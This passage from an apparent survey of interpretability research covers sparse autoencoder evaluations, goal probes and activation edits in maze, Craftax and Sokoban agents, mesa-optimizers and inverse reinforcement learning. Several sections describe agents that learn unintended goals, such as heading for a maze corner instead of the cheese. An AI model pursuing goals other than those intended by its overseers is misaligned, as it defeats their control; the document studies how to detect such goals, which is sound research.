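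They did not find the secret function. They argued that nobody could reasonably recover it from the weights, because the network had never learned it and had instead memorised the training examples and interpolated between them. Casper accepted the solution with a caveat. He agreed that the missing function was not a loss for interpretability research in general, but still thought it was a limitation. If networks often interpolate in this way, researchers who expect to find a neat program inside them may be looking for the wrong thing.

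Another researcher later examined the same network and disagreed. In a grid of the pairs with one row for each first number, the labels in every row follow one of six patterns, such as all 0s or 0s followed by 1s. The researcher argued that the network learns each row's pattern and then estimates where the labels should change. Four of the network's 1,024 hidden units, chosen by the researcher, were enough to match 98.7% of its outputs.

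The researcher also wrote weights by hand for a similar transformer that reproduced the secret function perfectly. This showed that the method could work but not that the trained network used it, as with ARC's handwritten networks for the second-largest number. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could learn the row patterns as rules and still place the changeover points by interpolation.

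The labelling function was public by then, but it didn't show which explanation was right. The later researcher was not certain of the new explanation, but pointed out that if it was right and the earlier one was wrong, a wrong explanation had passed the random replacement tests.

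## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data and on language models

Circuit discovery finds the attention heads and layers that contribute to a behaviour, but a single layer may carry information about thousands of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network designed to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of features, each a direction meant to represent one concept, and rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few of these features. Researchers can generate synthetic data from features they choose, then count how many the autoencoder finds. For language models, they rely on indirect scores because nobody knows the true features.

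### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers want such a tool because single units can be hard to interpret. For example, one unit in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in a layer of two activations. Feature A points right, B points up and C points down. If their strengths are a, b and c, the activations are

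(a, b − c)

When A has strength 0.5, B has strength 1 and C is absent, the activations are (0.5, 1), and anyone who knows the three directions can read off the strengths. If C is also active with strength 0.8, the activations become (0.5, 0.2). They would be the same if B had strength 0.2 and C were absent, so no method could tell the two cases apart from these activations alone. Superposition therefore works well only if features that interfere are rarely active together.

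A sparse autoencoder has two parts:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder turns it into z, a list of strengths with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the function f (often a ReLU) sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

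|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using features. Without this penalty, a dictionary of the directions right, left, up and down could reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, whatever features the network had. Researchers hope that the true features give the accurate reconstruction with the smallest penalty.

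Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct strengths. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the right three directions in the example. For the activations (0.5, 0.2), it outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activations exactly even though the true strengths were 0.5, 1 and 0.8.

Cui and colleagues proved that full recovery is possible when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. The proof also requires every pair of feature directions to be at least 90° apart. A space with d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so the guarantee covers at most 2d features.

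### Recovering planted features

Early tests on synthetic data, including those by Elhage and colleagues and by Sharkey and colleagues in 2022, suggested that autoencoders could recover planted features. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that such tests typically used only about two features per dimension. Dictionaries for language models often have 32 or more features per dimension.

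Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each synthetic activation vector from about 20 of them. They set the autoencoders to learn exactly 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time. Nobody would know the correct values of these settings for a language model. They then measured the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest learned one, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A planted feature counted as recovered if its similarity was above 0.8.

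The four designs tested control sparsity in different ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka requires the early part of the dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself, which encourages general concepts to form there.

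When all planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always outputting the average. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit allows fewer alternative descriptions of the data.

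In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one in 16 cases and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The uneven frequencies partly explain how a dictionary can miss most features and still reconstruct well, since the most common 8% of features account for just over half of all occurrences. That explanation doesn't apply when frequencies are equal, so there the three designs must have used directions that mixed several features together.

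### Partly random autoencoders on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations from its twelfth layer, which has 2,304 dimensions. Since they had no planted features to count, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that kept one part random:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
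- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction turn, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. That allows a turn of about 37°.
- The *frozen encoder* uses random weights to decide which inputs activate each feature. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores measured whether a dictionary had found the model's features, ordinary autoencoders should have scored much better than these versions. Korznikov and colleagues used three such scores besides reconstruction.

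The interpretability score tests whether a feature has a describable meaning. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate the feature and writes a description. A second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. Half of the 100 passages activate the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.90, and the best random version scored 0.87.

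Probing finds the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them. The trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and the best random version scored 0.69.

The editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for one word with those for another. After an edit from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The best random version of the autoencoder scored 0.73 on this test, slightly above the trained version's 0.72.

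Each comparison uses whichever random version did best on that test. In the full results for BatchTopK, no random version matched the trained one on every test.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained version on editing, and it also had the most freedom to learn.

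Korznikov and colleagues argue that even the soft-frozen decoder could hardly find true features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below one in 10³¹⁵. However, a direction that turns by 37° can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, while unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can't match a true feature, but it can move much closer to one, so its scores don't come from random directions alone. When directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting points, which limits the similarity they can gain with such a feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

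Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than random versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Training usually helped, then, and the learned features may still be useful. But the results show that a dictionary can score well without containing the true features, so a high score doesn't prove that the autoencoder recovered them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

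A probing test chooses from tens of thousands of features, so it will probably find one that fits a concept by chance. The test is also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it repeatedly on a single Gemma-2-2B autoencoder and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces noise. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and needs a difference of only 0.004. Two other common scores got worse as autoencoders trained for longer, and Chanin recommends dropping them.

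Because these scores are weak, it is also hard to tell whether TopK's success on synthetic data carries over to Gemma. Partly random versions of TopK scored close to the trained version there, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier advantage was an artefact of the simple synthetic data. That may be true, but the tests can't measure recovery, so they don't establish that TopK failed to recover Gemma's features.

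### A larger synthetic benchmark

One response to a misleading toy is to build a more realistic one. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many features form hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and never alongside another breed. Some features also tend to occur together. They recommend a dictionary with only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for language models probably can't hold every feature either.

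Matryoshka did best of the autoencoders, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. F1 is 1 when a learned feature is active on exactly the same inputs as its planted counterpart, and both misses and false alarms lower it. Probes trained on labelled examples of the planted features averaged 0.974. No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly, even though the data was designed to meet the method's main assumption.

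Differences in interference probably explain part of the contrast with the 7–9% recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found. With random directions, the combined interference from k active features in d dimensions is roughly √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. This ratio is about 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions, but only 0.21 for 34 in 768. The scores also measure different things, since F1 here averages over the 4,096 learned features and so doesn't count planted features that the dictionary missed.

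Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their benchmark carry over to language models because it reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen there:

- Matryoshka dictionaries have good features despite relatively poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit, a design that picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructs well but has poor features.
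- Ordinary probes detect known concepts better than autoencoders do.
- Allowing more active features catches more occurrences of a concept but causes more false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

This is useful evidence that the synthetic data resembles real activations in some respects, but reproducing known patterns is easier than predicting new ones. The patterns also mostly concern how designs compare, and they don't show what share of a language model's features any dictionary has found. Even the comparisons depend on the set-up. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings and measure of recovery, TopK came first and Matryoshka last.

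Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the more modest and defensible claim that the benchmark is a lower-bound test, since a design that fails on data made to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

The benchmark can also show why a design fails. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the planted features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. On a language model, this would have looked like progress because only the better reconstruction would have been visible.

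All these synthetic tests assume superposition, which some researchers now doubt. Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the early image model that supplied much of the original evidence. He instead blames weak interpretability tools and problems with the model's architecture. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer units are easy to interpret in image models with later architectural improvements. If the same is true of language models, data with planted overlapping features is a poor imitation of them. The autoencoders' mistakes on the synthetic data would still be failures, because superposition is present there by construction.

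### Whether the same features come back

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, but they can check whether different autoencoders find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

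Frozen random decoders would fail this test, because independent random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close to each other. So reproducibility separates learned directions from random ones much more clearly than the interpretability or probing scores do.

The unstable features also seem to matter less. They were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The individual directions changed from run to run but stayed within much the same region of activation space. Different runs can therefore describe much the same activations using different directions, which matters to anyone who wants to attach a meaning to each direction.

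Reproducibility also depends heavily on the amount of training data, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

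For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met this standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a standard ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who used it to decide when to end training would stop long before the individual features stabilized.

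The results look better under a looser standard. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK encoder and decoder gave the same reference counterpart for 67% of features. But a feature and its counterpart can have quite different meanings. In one ReLU example with low similarity, the small-data feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever someone studies individual features.

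A feature that appears in every training run can still be wrong. Autoencoders tend to merge two concepts that usually occur together into one feature, and every run may merge them in the same way because the correlation is the same. A feature also may not reflect anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that autoencoders got broadly similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A random transformer still passes on information about its input text, so some features may describe real patterns in the text.

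### Uses that don't require a complete dictionary

Defenders of sparse autoencoders accept many of these results but draw different conclusions from them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga takes the random-transformer result mainly as evidence that automatic feature descriptions are still poor, and expects them to improve as AI gets better at writing specific ones. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders, but accepting it means no longer using the interpretability score as evidence that they work.

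Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, and accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts. A researcher who already knows what to look for can label examples and train a probe, and the probes in SynthSAEBench beat every autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly moved from autoencoders to probes in 2025. But an autoencoder, unlike a probe, can reveal candidate concepts that nobody thought to label, which a researcher can then test by other means. An autoencoder can therefore be useful for discovery even if it misses most of a model's features, although it can't show that a worrying concept is absent.

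Autoencoders have also helped researchers trace circuits. Dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, so researchers add an error term that makes up the difference exactly. If a circuit depends heavily on the error term, researchers know that the dictionary has missed something important in that particular case. According to agarriga, Anthropic used this approach in a large study of circuits in one of its language models. By strengthening a single feature, Anthropic also made a version of Claude that constantly talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but not that the rest of the dictionary was correct.

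By 2026 Anthropic was describing sparse autoencoders as useful but limited. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) noted that the output of tools such as sparse autoencoders is still complicated and needs interpretation, and presented a method that turns activations directly into text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. In December the company's interpretability team prioritized safety work with nearer-term benefits over its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

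## Locating goals inside game-playing agents

Unlike sparse autoencoders, which are used to find any concept a network might represent, goal detectors target only its goals. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, described putting known rewards into toy models to test whether interpretability tools could recover them. He reported that "it was very easy to find how they did the planning", but he had come to consider these models unrealistic. He was therefore training a network to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. He expected to find candidate plans inside the network, each with an evaluation of how well it served the network's objective.

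Other researchers were already looking for goals in agents that solve mazes, and later work studied an agent that survives in a Minecraft-like world. All these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely.

### What a goal probe measures

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network many times, label each run with the fact, such as where the cheese is in a maze, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum also predicts the label on new runs, researchers can use it to read the fact from the activations.

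That may reveal nothing about the network, because the fact may be just as easy to read from the input. Suppose a network receives the positions of a mouse, m, and a piece of cheese, c, along a corridor. Two of its units compute

ReLU(c − m) and ReLU(m − c)

The sum of these activations is exactly the distance between the mouse and the cheese. No weighted sum of the raw positions, c and m, gives that distance for every pair of positions, so a probe that reads it from the activations shows that the network has calculated something. A probe for which side of the mouse the cheese is on doesn't show this, because a probe on the raw positions can also find the side by checking whether c − m is positive.

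Researchers train one probe on the agent's activations and another on the raw input as a baseline, then compare the scores. Activations can't contain more information about the cheese than the inputs that produced them, so the comparison measures how easy that information is to read, not how much of it is present.

A probe can beat the baseline even if the network doesn't use the fact the probe decodes. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as they do in circuit discovery.

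### Cheese, gem or corner

A goal detector from 2023 is based on the idea that an agent heading for an object must keep track of where the object is. Its developers studied networks that guide a mouse through a maze. They thought a cheese-seeking network chose its moves in its middle and later layers, so they expected those layers to retain the cheese's location. They expected the locations of other objects to be harder to find there.

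Researchers compared a cheese-seeking network with one that heads for the top-right corner and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese best in the cheese-seeking network. The researchers then added a red gem to the mazes. Probes on the cheese-seeking network located the cheese and the mouse well, but they located the gem about as poorly as probes on the random network did. The gem was also harder to read from the input image, but this doesn't seem to explain its low score, because the mouse was even harder to read from the image and the probes still located it well.

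The detector turns this pattern into a rule. The network takes one action in a maze, and the developers record the image and the activations. After 1,500 such observations, they train a probe for each candidate object and predict that the agent is seeking the object whose probe scores highest. Here the detector correctly identified the cheese, rather than the gem, as the agent's goal.

Its developers pointed out serious limits. The detector can't distinguish seeking from avoiding, because an agent that avoids cheese also has to represent where the cheese is. It needs a list of candidate goals, so it can't discover a goal that isn't on the list. It also missed the goal "go to the top right", because probes could read that location from every network tested.

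The missed corner matters most in practice because, like "go east" in the green door example, it is an unintended goal that training can produce and that an agent can pursue without tracking any object.

A probe for the intended object may find nothing. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game where agents often learn some goal other than the intended one of reaching a coin. Their evidence suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. A null result like this is a warning that the agent may not be pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead.

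### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested whether a maze agent uses the information about the cheese. The agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

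In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The network seems more likely to pursue cheese that is visually close, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" fully describes its goal.

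Mixed goals like these can still be fairly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offered 108 maze agents a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, a single ranking score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. But this result comes from observing the agents' choices, not their internals.

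About halfway through the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The team inspected them by eye and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

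The replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the square where it had to choose in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The network therefore uses these channels to locate the cheese, but they also carry other information.

A broader test gave weaker results. Replacements from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes. Replacements with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88%, so most of the effect had little to do with the cheese's location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the results were weaker than they would expect if their explanation were entirely accurate. They suggested that the channels they picked might have an unusually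 large influence on the agent's moves in general.

They could also redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest route to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the moves along it. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At a steady 0.695 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move route without deviating about 3% of the time, although it could recover from a wrong turn. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

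Another kind of edit worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the top-right corner worked only when they added the difference.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "retargetable", but the edits may have changed where the network registers the cheese rather than what it seeks. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and raising an activation in a cheese channel had an effect like moving it. Either edit could change the agent's path without changing its goal. To show that they had changed the goal itself, researchers would need to make the agent walk past cheese that it still registers and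 seek something else, such as the gem.

### The Craftax agent

Some alignment researchers hope to make that kind of change in advanced AI systems. If an agent has a general ability to search for ways to achieve goals, one part of it might specify the current goal. Rewriting that part would give the agent a new goal without retraining it, an idea known as retargeting the search.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes an attempt to create a simple test case. The researcher alternately trained a small agent to collect blue keys and purple keys, and it learned to switch quickly between them. The researcher hoped to find the part of the agent that stored the target colour and set it to a colour the agent had never learned to collect, but had not found that part at the time of writing.

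In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush tried a richer environment called Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. He trained a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps. Because the game rewards many achievements, he thought it might encourage long-term reasoning that the agent could direct at different goals.

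Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several likely goals it was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next task obvious. If it had the materials for a tool it needed, for example, anyone could guess that it would make the tool. Bush then used the directions the probes had found to push the agent's activations towards other goals, but the agent didn't pursue them.

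Bush concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. His evidence is good for the goals he listed and for representations that a weighted sum can detect. But the agent might represent goals in a more complicated form, or have goals that weren't on the list. A goal that never changes could also be built into the weights without appearing in the activations, which vary from one situation to the next.

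Bush therefore looked for goals in the weights. He made copies of the agent and trained each on a different reward for another 50 million steps, penalising changes to the weights. One copy received rewards only for killing cows. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent match the retrained copy on the new task. After different transplants, the agent hunted cows, crafted torches, or built bridges across water. Changing at most 1% of the weights could therefore redirect the agent, although steering its activations had failed.

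Bush nevertheless calls the result inconclusive, because it fits two accounts of the agent. The copied weights may be part of a system that judges how well each action serves a goal, or they may simply strengthen reflexes, such as "if there is a cow nearby, attack it". He thinks the agent was probably not evaluating long-term plans. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already had reason to do in the ordinary game, so it could have learned the relevant reflexes before retraining.

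The agent also seems to have separate weights for separate goals. Bush found no shared set of weights that he could redirect to any goal, as retargeting the search requires. He suggests this may matter less for agents based on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from their training text.

The method has other limits as a goal detector. To find the cow-hunting weights, Bush had to choose cow hunting as the goal and train an agent to do it. The result shows how to change the agent's behaviour but not what its original goal was. The penalty on weight changes probably also helped to concentrate the changes in a small number of weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the forum version of the write-up, calls the research preliminary and says that Bush was "unsuccessful in locating and retargeting a goal-directed reasoning capability".

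### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have had much more success with Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single careless move, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can make a level impossible.

The Sokoban agents use a recurrent network design that DeepMind introduced in 2019, in which three layers run three times before each move. The design has no model of the game and no search procedure, but the network behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters. Making it wait six steps before its first move raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

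Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network with this design and probed it for a plan. One set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction, and another predicted whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. Both did far better than probes on the raw board, the opposite of the Craftax result. This baseline is easier to beat than the one in Craftax, since the raw-board probes in the main comparison were given at most a 3 × 3 patch of the board. Still, the predictions for individual squares formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the agent had extra time.

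To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and marked the first step of the long route. In 200 levels that tested the agent's own path, it then took the long route 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for edits in random directions. In another 200 that tested the path of a box, the edits succeeded 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random directions.

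These levels were handcrafted, and the edit needed changes before it worked on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise version, which raises a probe's reading to a chosen value while changing the activations as little as possible. In the table of their results, the average effect is how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended, and the best case counts a success if any of the available alternatives worked.

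| What the probe predicts | F1 score (1 is perfect) | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the representation it reads hardly affects the agent. Only edits made with the probe for box directions have a strong effect, and even these tend to fail when they would trap a box.

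*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later showed how to read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each laid out like the game board, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. In a "box down" channel, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

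Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes, raising the success rate from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent. The probe edits were less effective because the probes gave some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

By examining the weights between these channels, the team worked out much of the planning algorithm:

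- The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It continues straight ahead where possible and turns when something blocks the way.
- Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can form.
- Where two routes for a box compete, each direction suppresses the others, and the strongest wins.

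The team tested the third step by making the negative activations positive in cases from 512 levels. In the channels that store moves further ahead, this stopped the network from erasing the route 85.1% of the time. In the channels for more immediate moves, it did so 48.9% of the time, perhaps because negative activations there also have other uses.

The explanation also helped them fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain routes by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. A wrong explanation probably would not have suggested this fix.

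Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar structures. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 that the team had labelled by hand in the original. All four had weights that extend routes, and most showed clear competition between directions. These networks were more consistent than the ones trained to combine shuffles, which differed in the families of matrices they used.

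The network's designers probably made its learned algorithm easier to find by giving it a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which lets researchers lay the activations over the level and look for routes. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan. The account of the Sokoban network is also incomplete. It doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, and 21 of the network's channels have no clear meaning.

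### Why a plan is not a goal

A plan is a sequence of moves, and a goal is what makes an agent prefer one sequence to another. Researchers can find and edit the plan without finding the goal. The edits to the Sokoban agent mostly sent it or a box along a different route to the same kind of target, and the agent still tried to solve the level. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one.

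Garriga-Alonso had expected to find an evaluation attached to each plan. In 2024 he and the rest of Taufeeque's team tried to find one with a trained probe and failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A year later they found something closer to an evaluation. The strength of the activations along a route acts as a rough score, because it determines which route the network takes.

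This score differs from the reward used in training. The game deducts 0.1 points for every step, so a short route earns more than a long one, but the activations don't seem to record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when it had two squares left and the longer route had three.

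The network therefore seems to choose the route it completes first, or the stronger one if two are completed at the same time. In ordinary levels the first route completed is usually the shortest, because routes grow one square at a time. This is a small success for goal detection, because by studying the mechanism the team identified a preference that differs from the training reward and showed how it affects the agent's choices.

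In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues aim to determine whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". They describe the network they studied as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They claim to have found plans, a model of how moves change the board, and "sort of a value function" inside it. That function helps the network choose between routes to a target, but someone could not edit it to replace the goal "put the boxes on the targets" with a different one.

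The network may have no such setting. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush says that retargeting is infeasible in Sokoban. Every level has the same objective, so nothing in training favors storing that objective separately. The goal is probably built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. It might be possible to make the network treat an ordinary square as a target, but, as with the cheese, that would change what the network detects without changing its goal.

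The difference between a mistaken belief and a different goal also matters for language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to decode a map of a grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers then judge the model's moves against both this map and the real grid. A model that walks into a dead end may still be pursuing its assigned goal if its map shows a way through. But the researchers assigned that goal themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the method could discover an unknown goal.

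## Inferring goals from behaviour in grid worlds

Researchers can also look for an agent's goal without examining its network. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward was often a much more compact description of behaviour than the behaviour itself.

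The right reward would also help predict what the agent does in situations nobody has observed. But behaviour rarely singles out one reward.

### Many rewards fit one policy

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with a coin and an exit both at the right end, and it always walks right. A reward for getting the coin explains this behaviour, but so does a reward for reaching the exit or for walking right. More runs in the same corridor won't show which explanation is correct. Moving the coin to the left end would distinguish the coin from the exit, since an agent that seeks the coin will then turn left and one that seeks the exit will still walk right. To distinguish reaching the exit from walking right, we have to move the exit too.

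Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each square and adds

γΦ(next square) − Φ(current square)

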